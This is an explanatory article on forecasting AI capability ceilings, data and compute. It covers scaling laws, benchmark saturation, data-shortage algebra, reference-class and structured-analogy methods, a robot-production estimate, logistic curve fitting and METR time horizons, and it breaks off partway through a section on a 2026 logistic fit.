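# Estimating AI capability ceilings, training data and compute by analogy with past technologies

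## What a capability ceiling and a resource stock are

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on how capable AI systems can become and how much data and computing power will be available to developers. The capability ceiling is the level at which the measured ability of AI systems would stop rising. A resource stock is the total amount of something that exists at a given time, such as all public text or all installed AI chips. Forecasters cannot observe the ceiling before systems reach it and have no full count of the stocks, so they rely on comparisons with things they know more about, such as aircraft, transistors, oil fields and the human brain.

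Serious opinion varies widely. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2025 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They could not rule out either a plateau at about the October 2025 level or systems that broadly surpass humans by 2030.

### Training, tokens and FLOP

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The developer feeds the model text, the model predicts each next piece, called a token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. One token is about 0.8 of an English word, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens. Researchers call the average prediction error the loss, and lower is better. Later stages, which developers call post-training,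 refine the model with worked examples or with rewards for good answers.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore about 6ND. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This is the total number of operations, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

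Numbers of this size are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, more than two OOMs above Chinchilla. The report estimates that training compute grows about 5x, or 0.7 OOMs, a year.

Developers spend this much because it has worked. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss fell along a power law, a curve that becomes a straight line when both axes count in factors of ten. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute optimally cut it by about 11%. Each further 11% cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Small cuts in loss have nonetheless come with large gains in what models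 can do. The usual explanation is that good prediction requires real skills. For example, a model cannot reliably predict what follows "37 × 24 =" without getting the multiplication right. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph.

Forecasts of training data depend heavily on how developers split extra compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for runs of every length. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla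 with the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and it outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

Their result is the source of a common rule of thumb, 20 training tokens per parameter. Take a hundredfold increase in compute. Under the 2020 advice it calls for about 3.5 times as much text, and under the 2022 advice for ten times as much. Anyone who forecast demand for text in 2021 was exposed to a large error that had nothing to do with how much text exists. (Many developers now go well past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.)

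### The ceiling of a method, of the field and of a test

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that shows how a ceiling can arise:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. The terms with N and D shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E stays the same because text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would make errors. E is a lower limit on prediction error. It does not give a capability ceiling, because no accepted formula converts prediction error into the ability to write software or run a laboratory.

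The formula is more useful for estimating a method ceiling, which is the most that one way of building AI can deliver, here with a fixed supply of text. As the model grows without limit, the loss approaches E + B/D^β but never falls below it. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) found in a toy model that growing the AI model alone gains the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute before progress flattens. Hobbs and colleagues report a more contested argument for a method ceiling. Some experts hold that current systems work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and by filling gaps between remembered examples. If so, the present approach would stall at some level until developers found a more flexible and data-efficient way to reason. Other researchers dispute the premise and point to evidence that advanced models perform key elements of reasoning.

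The field ceiling is the most that any method could deliver. It is at least as high as the ceiling of any particular method and may be far higher, so even a correct estimate of a method ceiling gives only a lower bound for the field. For example, most gains through the early 2020s came from larger training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift since January 2025 towards post-training and towards letting models work longer on each answer, writing out intermediate steps. A forecaster who had estimated the limit of larger training runs exactly would still have missed the gains from these other methods.

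The top score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is a property of the test, not of the system taking it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on eight. A system that answers every question correctly will score 92, and one that scores 97 has quite possibly been exposed to the key. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that benchmark builders copy such errors from older tests into newer ones. One leading reward model, a model that grades other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels Land detected 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

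So a flat line on a chart of scores may reflect the test alone. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the leading models and their scores are close to the best it seems to allow. By their index, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how the index handles test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. A 1,000-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86% falls in the "high" band under this convention, but in the "very low" band if all 1,000 questions count. When the team used full question counts, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

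Their clearest case, which does not rely on an index, is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Many of the tasks that models kept failing had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum. Earlier benchmarks in that state became informative again when a new kind of model arrived, as one would expect if the older models had reached a method ceiling but the field had not reached a ceiling.

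### Stock, flow and demand

The stock of a resource is also easy to confuse with its flow and with demand for it. The stock is what exists now, the flow is what each year adds, and demand is what developers want to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. This effective stock excludes low-quality text and is adjusted upwards because a model can usefully train on the same text several times.

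Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024, an amount comparable to the whole existing stock. The stock grows much more slowly than this, because much of the new text goes to closed platforms and messaging apps that search engines do not reach, old pages disappear, and filters discard most of what is left. They estimated that the part of the web that search engines index grows by 0 to 10% a year, a judgement based on indirect signs such as the number of internet users. A better estimate would change little, because growth of 20% instead of 10% would add only about 0.4 OOMs to the stock over a decade. Demand, which they measure by the size of the largest training datasets, has been growing by 0.38 OOMs, or 2.4x, every year.

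"Demand" for text has an odd meaning here, because training does not use text up, and any number of developers can train on the same page. Forecasters compare the stock with the largest single dataset, so "running out" means that one training run would use the whole stock. Burning a barrel of oil, by contrast, removes it from the stock. Chips are in between, because a training run occupies them for some months and then releases them, but they wear out or become obsolete over years.

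### When demand meets the stock

Most forecasts of a data shortage rest on one piece of algebra. Let D be demand today, growing by a factor g each year, and let S be a fixed stock. After t years demand is D × gᵗ. It meets the stock when D × gᵗ = S. Dividing by D and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

If the stock is 800 units and demand starts at 100 units and doubles every year, demand equals the stock after t = ln(8)/ln(2) = 3 years. It rises to 200 units in the first year, 400 in the second and 800 in the third.

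In the example, the crossing date is more sensitive to the growth rate than to the size of the stock. Doubling the stock to 1,600 units delays the crossing by one year, while cutting growth from 100% to 50% a year moves it from three years to just over five. At the 2.4x a year that Villalobos and colleagues measured, a tenfold error in the stock shifts the date by only 2.6 years, so a very rough estimate of the amount of text can still produce a fairly narrow range of dates. If the stock itself grows by a factor h each year, the denominator becomes ln(g) − ln(h). With h = 1.1, the crossing in the example moves from 3 years to about 3.5. If h is as large as g, demand never catches up.

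The rule fails for resources that get used up. If an oil reserve holds 100 times this year's consumption and consumption grows 2% a year, the rule gives 233 years, which is when a single year's consumption would equal the original reserve. The reserve would run out after about 55 years, because each year's consumption reduces what is left.

Even for text, the formula assumes constant growth, and growth that fast cannot last. The crossing date is best read as the latest date by which developers will have to find other data, use data more efficiently, or slow down.

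### Analogy, extrapolation and causal models

One way to estimate the inputs to such a calculation, or a ceiling itself, is trend extrapolation, which extends the past record of the quantity. For example, someone can multiply dataset sizes by 2.4 for each coming year without knowing why they grow. The weakness of this method is that all the data come from before any bend in the curve. Fitting a logistic curve, which levels off, is an attempt to find the bend despite this.

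A causal model forecasts a quantity from the factors that determine it. If training compute is C = 6ND, where N is parameters and D is tokens, and developers use 20 tokens per parameter, then N = D/20 and D = √(20C/6). If compute grows 5x a year, datasets should therefore grow by √5, or about 2.2x, a year, which is close to the observed trend. The causal forecast diverges from extrapolation once limits on chips, electricity or money slow the growth of compute, because extrapolation just continues the past trend. Villalobos and colleagues made both kinds of forecast, found that they agreed until around 2030, and weighted them equally.

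No comparable model exists for capability ceilings. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the laws linking scale to performance are observed trends, "not immutable rules", and that theory justifies them only in part. People turn to analogy because, if the mechanism is unclear and AI's own progress has not yet begun to level off, only the histories of other technologies show progress levelling off. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, describes the basic procedure, which is to find three to five similar past cases (a reference class) and use their average outcome as a baseline.

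Past technologies have followed different growth curves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attaches a historical case to each of four scenarios for 2030. Passenger aircraft speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at around 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed. Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades. DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new techniques replaced old ones. An observer in the middle of any of these booms would have seen much the same rapid improvement. The cases illustrate the scenarios but don't show which is likely, and the OECD team gave no probabilities. A forecast by analogy therefore depends mostly on which case the forecaster chooses.

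Forecasters usually combine these methods. The biological anchors report, published by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020, estimates when AI could match human abilities. It starts with an analogy, using the computing rate of the human brain as an anchor, a known quantity that stands in for an unknown one. A causal model then converts that rate into the compute needed to train a comparable network. The report extrapolates trends in chip prices and algorithms to estimate the year in which somebody could afford that compute. It caps spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, a figure Cotra based on a second analogy, to past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. *Forecasting* lists the biological anchors method under trend extrapolation but also introduces it as a reference class, and both labels fit. Someone who thinks the brain is a poor guide to what a computer needs can reject the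 anchor and still use the price trend.

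## How to choose past cases for comparison

Two procedures limit a forecaster's freedom to pick whichever past case supports the answer they prefer. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster collects many similar past cases and places the new case within the spread of their outcomes. In structured analogies, experts each name a few cases and rate their similarity to the new one, and a fixed rule turns the ratings into a forecast.

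### Reference class forecasting

People who plan a project usually think about the project itself. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, called this the inside view and argued that it makes forecasts too optimistic, because planners treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Taking the outside view means ignoring the project's details and looking at how similar projects turned out.

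The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made the mistake himself. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel that expected to need another 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the current team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

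Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into three steps for transport planners:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Establish the probability distribution of their outcomes.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For the curriculum team, the reference class is the other teams the expert remembered, and the distribution of outcomes is a 40% chance of failure and a 60% chance of finishing in seven to ten years. A slightly below-average team belongs towards the slow end. This method moves the first guess towards the class average and widens the range of uncertainty to match the spread in the class.

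The UK government made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5%, though a budget that already allows for past overruns is harder to exceed.

Road planners can draw on hundreds of finished roads, but nobody has a list of AI technologies that reached their ceilings. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and some AI forecasts concern such outcomes.

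### Structured analogies

People who reason from analogies tend to find one that supports their forecast and then stop looking. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, proposed a procedure to prevent this:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target situation and, where possible, a list of its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations.
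3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule, such as adopting the outcome of the highest-rated analogy.

One expert, for instance, had to predict how a hostile bid for a telecommunications company would end. The expert rated three past cases for similarity, giving a bank takeover 8, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of facilities 3. The bank takeover, which was rated highest, had gone through at about the price first offered, so the forecast under the rule was that the telecommunications bid would too.

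Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a threat to bomb a neighbouring country's dam. They disguised the ones that had already happened and offered between three and six possible outcomes for each, so random guessing would be right 28% of the time. Experts without a method made 106 forecasts, of which 32% were correct. Experts using the procedure made 97 forecasts, of which 46% were correct, and did better than the first group in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy rose to 60% when the expert had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one.

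The rule also made better forecasts from the experts' analogies than the experts did themselves. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies he or she had just supplied. Only 25% of those forecasts were correct, while the rule would have been correct 45% of the time. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

The 60% figure is weak evidence for the procedure because it rests on 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, and the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. People who can recall two takeovers from their own working lives may also know more about takeovers, in which case the procedure explains only part of the result.

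The larger difficulty for AI is that experts in the test predicted decisions, such as which of three ways a strike would end. Estimating a quantity that could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude is a very different task, and the evidence on quantities is thinner and mixed. Green and Armstrong describe an earlier study in which students estimated how long an assignment would take. Those who first recalled similar assignments were less over-optimistic and twice as likely to finish early. In another earlier study, a method based on similar cases predicted the sales of two promoted products no better than an expert buyer did. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, had better results with film revenues, which they forecast more accurately by weighting past films by similarity than by using regression models. But studios release many films,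 and the revenue of each is on record within months.

The evidence is also mixed on how many cases to use. Lovallo and colleagues found that, for private-equity investments, a whole reference class worked better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In the conflict test, the single closest analogy gave more accurate forecasts than any of the four rules that combined every analogy, which were 39% or 40% accurate. Both findings could be right, because averaging over many cases removes some of the effect of luck when luck plays a large part in each outcome, as it does in investment, whereas adding a poor analogy when forecasting a strike may only add confusion.

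### Mechanism, width and failures

Neither procedure defines similarity. *The Outside View's Domain* satirizes this omission in an invented dialogue. Plato observes that sleep comes from waking and waking from sleep, and asks his companion to conclude that life likewise comes from death. When the companion objects that the two cases are different, Plato accuses him of ignoring the research on the outside view.

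A past technology is a better guide to where AI will level off if a similar mechanism limits both. Passenger jets stopped getting faster largely because drag rises steeply close to the speed of sound. A forecaster who compares AI to jets should be able to name what would limit AI in the way drag limited jets. A shortage of text or electricity might, but these limits are less fixed than the properties of air, because developers can look for other data or build power stations.

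The breadth of the comparison set matters just as much. In 2008 the racehorse Big Brown had won the first two races of the American Triple Crown, and betting odds implied a 77% chance that he would win the third, in which he finished last. About 40% of horses in his position over the previous 130 years had succeeded, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Why We Make Bad Decisions* (2010). The example comes from the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin, whose *The Outside View* splits the same record at 1950. The success rate was nearly 90% before that year and 15% after it, and he suggests better breeding and larger fields as reasons for the drop.

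The narrower class was better here because racing had changed, but it contained only twenty horses. Narrowing it again, to horses as fast as Big Brown, would have left a handful. Reference classes for AI quickly run into the same trade-off between similarity and number of cases. "Technologies since 1800" has plenty of members, but they have little in common with a language model. Members of "neural networks since 2012" are much more similar, but none of their histories is finished. A forecaster can at least try classes of several widths and report how much the estimate changes.

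Leaving failures out of the comparison class also biases the forecast. Suppose the curriculum expert had remembered only the teams that finished, and that their times were spread evenly between seven and ten years. The median would have been 8.5 years. If the 40% that gave up are included, it takes 9.5 years for half of all teams to finish, and the forecast must also include a large chance of never finishing. Histories of technology usually have this gap, because people write about the transistor and forget the devices that improved quickly for five years and then stalled. A class drawn from famous technologies will therefore overstate how long fast progress lasts.

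### Who picks the cases

Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to global warming, and their result illustrates how the choice of cases can determine the answer. They searched the literature and asked experts for earlier cases of widespread alarm over predicted harm. They received 71 proposals and kept the 26 that met three criteria: forecasts of catastrophe from human effects on the environment, endorsement by experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action (Green 2011, *The Global Warming Alarm*). By their coding, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and governments had acted in 23 cases and done harm in 20. They concluded that the warming alarm would do harm too.

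Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) gave the full list to a committee of the US Congress in *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*. It includes asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol and brain damage, and the effects of second-hand tobacco smoke. These are among the best-established hazards in public health, so it is hard to see how anyone could count all three as inaccurate forecasts.

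The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach and checked the two cases he knew about. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, he noted that Green and Armstrong had scored the alarm over power lines and cancer as −1, meaning an effect in the wrong direction. He understood the consensus to be that power lines have no effect on cancer, which would be a 0. They had also given −1 to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes, which read literally means that breathing radon saves lives. Gelman also objected to the comparison class. The risks from power lines and radon have a clear upper bound, which for radon is several thousand cancers a year in the United States, and he thought that comparing them with melting ice caps trivialised the larger risk.

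A mechanical rule gave no protection here, because every possible rule gives the same forecast once all 26 cases are labelled "inaccurate". The wording of the request probably mattered too, because people remember a mistaken warning as an alarm and a correct one as a safety regulation. The two researchers also coded the cases themselves, after other work had already led them to call the warming alarm an "anti-scientific political movement". To their credit, they sought nominations from people who believed in the alarm, and they published the list and the codes, so Gelman could check them.

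The same thing could easily happen with AI. Requests for "overhyped technologies" and "technologies that transformed the economy" will produce lists with almost no overlap. People who disagree about the answer should agree on the criteria before anyone looks up the outcomes, and someone with no stake in the forecast should code the cases.

### A full example: robot production

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) combined an outside and an inside view to estimate how quickly factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and about 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten months. They gave less weight to the humanoid trend because so few humanoids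 are made and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

They chose a reference class of cases in which a sudden shock, always a war, forced up the output of complex goods. They compared the factor by which production grew each year before the shock with the factor after it. The last column of the table divides the later factor by the earlier one.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
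|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0x | 1.7x | about 1.7 |

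Denain and Rivière took 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. This range excludes rubber at the top and drones at the bottom, although drones are the only product in the table that they also count as robots. If they had used the drone figure, the low end of their forecast would have been lower.

They multiplied the current growth rate by both ends of the range. Quadruped output that doubles every ten months grows 2.3x a year. Multiplying by 1.4 and 2.2 gives 3.2x and 5.1x, or a doubling roughly every five to seven months (they give five to eight). They then imagined a shock at the end of 2027 followed by three years of faster growth, which gave 10 to 30 million humanoids and 15 to 60 million quadrupeds a year by the end of 2030.

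The reference class could not show what would limit production, so Denain and Rivière also looked at factories and parts. With unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Most parts are plentiful, and the tightest constraint is the precision reducer, a set of gears that trades a motor's speed for the force a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and their humanoid design uses six, so current supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. They thought a demand shock could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

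With both limits included, they judged 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. For quadrupeds their central estimate was 8 to 15 million. The top of the plausible humanoid range and the top of the quadruped range only reach the bottom of the corresponding reference-class ranges. The inside view is the cautious one here, unlike in Kahneman's story, because a growth rate borrowed from wartime tanks does not account for the supply of gears. But the check also involves guesswork, since the 10- to 30-fold rise in reducers is a judgement that largely determines the humanoid figure.

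### The previous generation of AI as a reference class

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that using the AI of a few years ago as the past case has repeatedly led forecasters to expect too little. It is the obvious choice because it has the same name and often comes from the same companies.

In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a computer can do only what a programmer can specify in rules that cover every contingency. That was a fair description of most software at the time, but over the following decade neural networks learned many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. By the late 2010s the leading systems were good at prediction from labelled examples, and a popular book described AI to businesses as "prediction machines". Systems that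 generate text and images then became the field's main focus. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

These forecasters described the limits of one method but mistook them for the limits of the field. The old systems looked like their successors but worked differently.

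Erdil sees the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from a finding that language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages. A separate study of computer vision had found that automation would be cost-effective for only 23% of the tasks that vision systems could take over. He applied that share to the 20%, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Saving about 15% of the cost of each gives a total of 4.6% × 15%, or about 0.7%. The calculation is sound for a better version of the language models of 2023, but it omits tasks that those models could not do at all, and Erdil expects most of the gains to come from those tasks. Most of the ten years remain, so this is a criticism of Acemoglu's method, and his estimate could still prove right.

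Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks it cannot do yet. His examples are a selected set, however, since all of them are forecasts that were too low. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon also generalised from the AI of his day, and his forecast was too high. In 1965, after the first programs had proved theorems and played board games, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

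### Four analogies for AI

The table below scores four possible analogies for AI's capability ceiling from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on three criteria. The first is whether progress came from a mechanism similar to AI's, namely more computation and better algorithms. The second is whether the record measures the technology's performance rather than its price or spread. The third is whether the technology has many uses, as AI does. The scores are rough judgements, and several could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

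| Analogy | Mechanism | Performance | Many uses | Total | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | About 30 years of fast gains, then a plateau |
| Transistor density | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Steady doubling for about 50 years |
| Electrification | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Decades from first use to wide economic effect; no estimate of a ceiling |
| Chess programs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | AI passes the best humans and keeps improving |

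Transistors and chess programs have the same total score but support different forecasts. Chess programs beat the world champion in 1997 and kept improving, so human ability was not a ceiling for them, but they only play chess. Transistors have many uses, but their density is an input to computing and a poor measure of how well a computer reasons. Dropping the third criterion would put chess programs two points ahead, while dropping the second would put transistors one point ahead.

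The forecast also depends on the starting date chosen for AI. If AI's fast progress began in 2012, when neural networks started to dominate the field, the aircraft analogy implies a plateau in the early 2040s, and the transistor analogy implies that doubling could continue until the early 2060s. If it began with the first neural networks of the 1950s, the aircraft analogy implies that AI should have reached its plateau in the 1980s.

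## Estimating a capability ceiling from a growth curve

The histories of aircraft, transistors and chess programs support different forecasts for AI, and they don't show which of these technologies AI resembles. Some forecasters therefore fit an S-curve to past measurements of AI itself and take the level at which the curve flattens as the ceiling. This works fairly well once the data cover at least half of the curve. Before that, the data are compatible with a very wide range of ceilings.

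### The logistic curve

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

S(t) = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t₀)))

S(t) is the level at time t, and M is the ceiling. The midpoint t₀ is when S reaches half of M. It is also the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up. The parameter a is the relative growth rate at the very start, when the curve is almost exponential. The relative growth rate at any time is a × (1 − S/M), so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. It has fallen by 10% when S is at 10% of the ceiling, and by half at the midpoint.

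To estimate M early, a forecaster must therefore detect a very small slowdown. The table below shows two curves that both start by doubling every year. Curve A has a ceiling of 100 and reaches its midpoint in year 10. Curve B has a ceiling of 1,000 and reaches its midpoint 3.3 years later, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings.

| Year | Curve A (ceiling 100) | Curve B (ceiling 1,000) | B divided by A |
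|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.56 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 80 | 286 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 990 | 9.9 |

If each measurement could be off by 10%, nobody could tell the curves apart in year 6. Even in year 8, a slightly lower starting growth rate for curve B would hide much of the gap. The difference becomes obvious only around curve A's midpoint.

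### How much of the curve must be visible

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the errors in logistic fits by running about 35,000 fits on simulated data. They generated points along part of a known curve, added random errors of a chosen size, fitted a logistic curve to the result and compared the fitted ceiling with the true one. They repeated this for many error sizes and lengths of history, and published look-up tables for the uncertainty in M, a and t₀.

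By their rule of thumb, the estimate of M will be within 20% of the truth, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) describes the same study but gives 40,000 fits and 95% confidence.

The half-curve condition is hard to use because nobody can know that half the curve is visible without already knowing M. In year 10 of the table, curve B is at 91. An observer who took this for the midpoint would put the ceiling at 182, when it is 1,000. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, so the 20% allows for measurement error but not for the possibility that the real process follows some other curve.

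By 2007 Modis had spent 22 years fitting logistic curves to historical data, two or three a day, and he admits that later data had overturned some excellent fits. He thinks the method needs something that multiplies and a limited niche for it to fill. A virus spreading through a town and a new product with a limited number of buyers both fit this description well. He also accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve as enough justification on its own. AI capability does not clearly meet either standard. Nobody has identified a niche that fills up as models improve, and whether the data cover a large section of the curve is the point in dispute.

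Modis also warns that, whatever software the forecaster uses, the fitted curve tends to flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this bias worse. He compensates by running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, usually the one that gives recent points the most weight. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He correctly replies that this error was within the expected range, but a range that wide would not help much with most decisions.

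Modis's forecast for Microsoft depends on which quantity he fits. If Microsoft is a permanent company, he reasons, the S-curve should describe its yearly revenue, which will level off. If it is a passing phenomenon, like a single product, the curve should describe its total revenue since its founding, so yearly revenue will peak and then decline. In 2007 he favoured the forecast of a decline, unless Microsoft changed so much that it became in effect a different species. Its yearly revenue has instead grown more than fivefold, from about $51 billion to about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year. Modis could argue that cloud computing did change Microsoft that much, but such a broad exception would excuse almost any failed forecast.

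### Aircraft speed and successive S-curves

When one technology levels off, another sometimes replaces it and begins its own S-curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the airspeed record as an example. As Alexander understands it, the record reflects three or four generations of engines, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its physical limits, and then a better technology replaced it. The last generation, ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress incoming air, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, but nobody had a strong enough economic reason to build a successor.

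A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the speed records in 1939, when a German propeller plane had just reached 755 km/h, might have estimated a ceiling of 850 km/h. That would have been a very good estimate of the method ceiling for propellers, since the fastest piston-engined racing planes have only reached about that speed. It would have been too low by a factor of four as an estimate of the field ceiling for aircraft in general.

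Fitting the curve to the records of every engine type does not solve the problem. Modis says that a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that already occur in the data. If competitors launched powerful new products many times during the period, the forecast already allows for another launch. Data from propeller planes alone contain no change of engine, so a jet would invalidate the forecast. Including two changes of engine means assuming that more will follow, which can also be wrong. The current record, which an American SR-71 set in 1976, has stood for 50 years.

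The field ceiling also depends on what counts as an aircraft. The X-15 rocket plane reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it does not hold the usual airspeed record because a bomber had to carry it into the air. Passenger jet speeds levelled off around 1960, at about a quarter of the SR-71's speed. Depending on the measure, aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, in 1967 or in 1976.

### METR's time horizons

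The most disputed growth curve in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes half the time. As METR explained in a March 2026 review of its methods, the test suite has about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. METR times people on the tasks where it can, and researchers estimate the rest. Each AI system typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

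p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. (This is a logistic curve as well, but it describes one system on tasks of different lengths. It has no bearing on a ceiling over time.)

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, which is the same as fitting an exponential to the horizons. It originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3x a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised series with more tasks, and the recent trend looked steeper. One analysis of the revision, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), puts growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024.

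### The logistic fit of 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, argue that METR's data do not support an exponential. In February 2026, the three Wharton researchers fitted a logistic curve to the horizons and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. METR had also tried logistic curves, but found inflection points far in the future.

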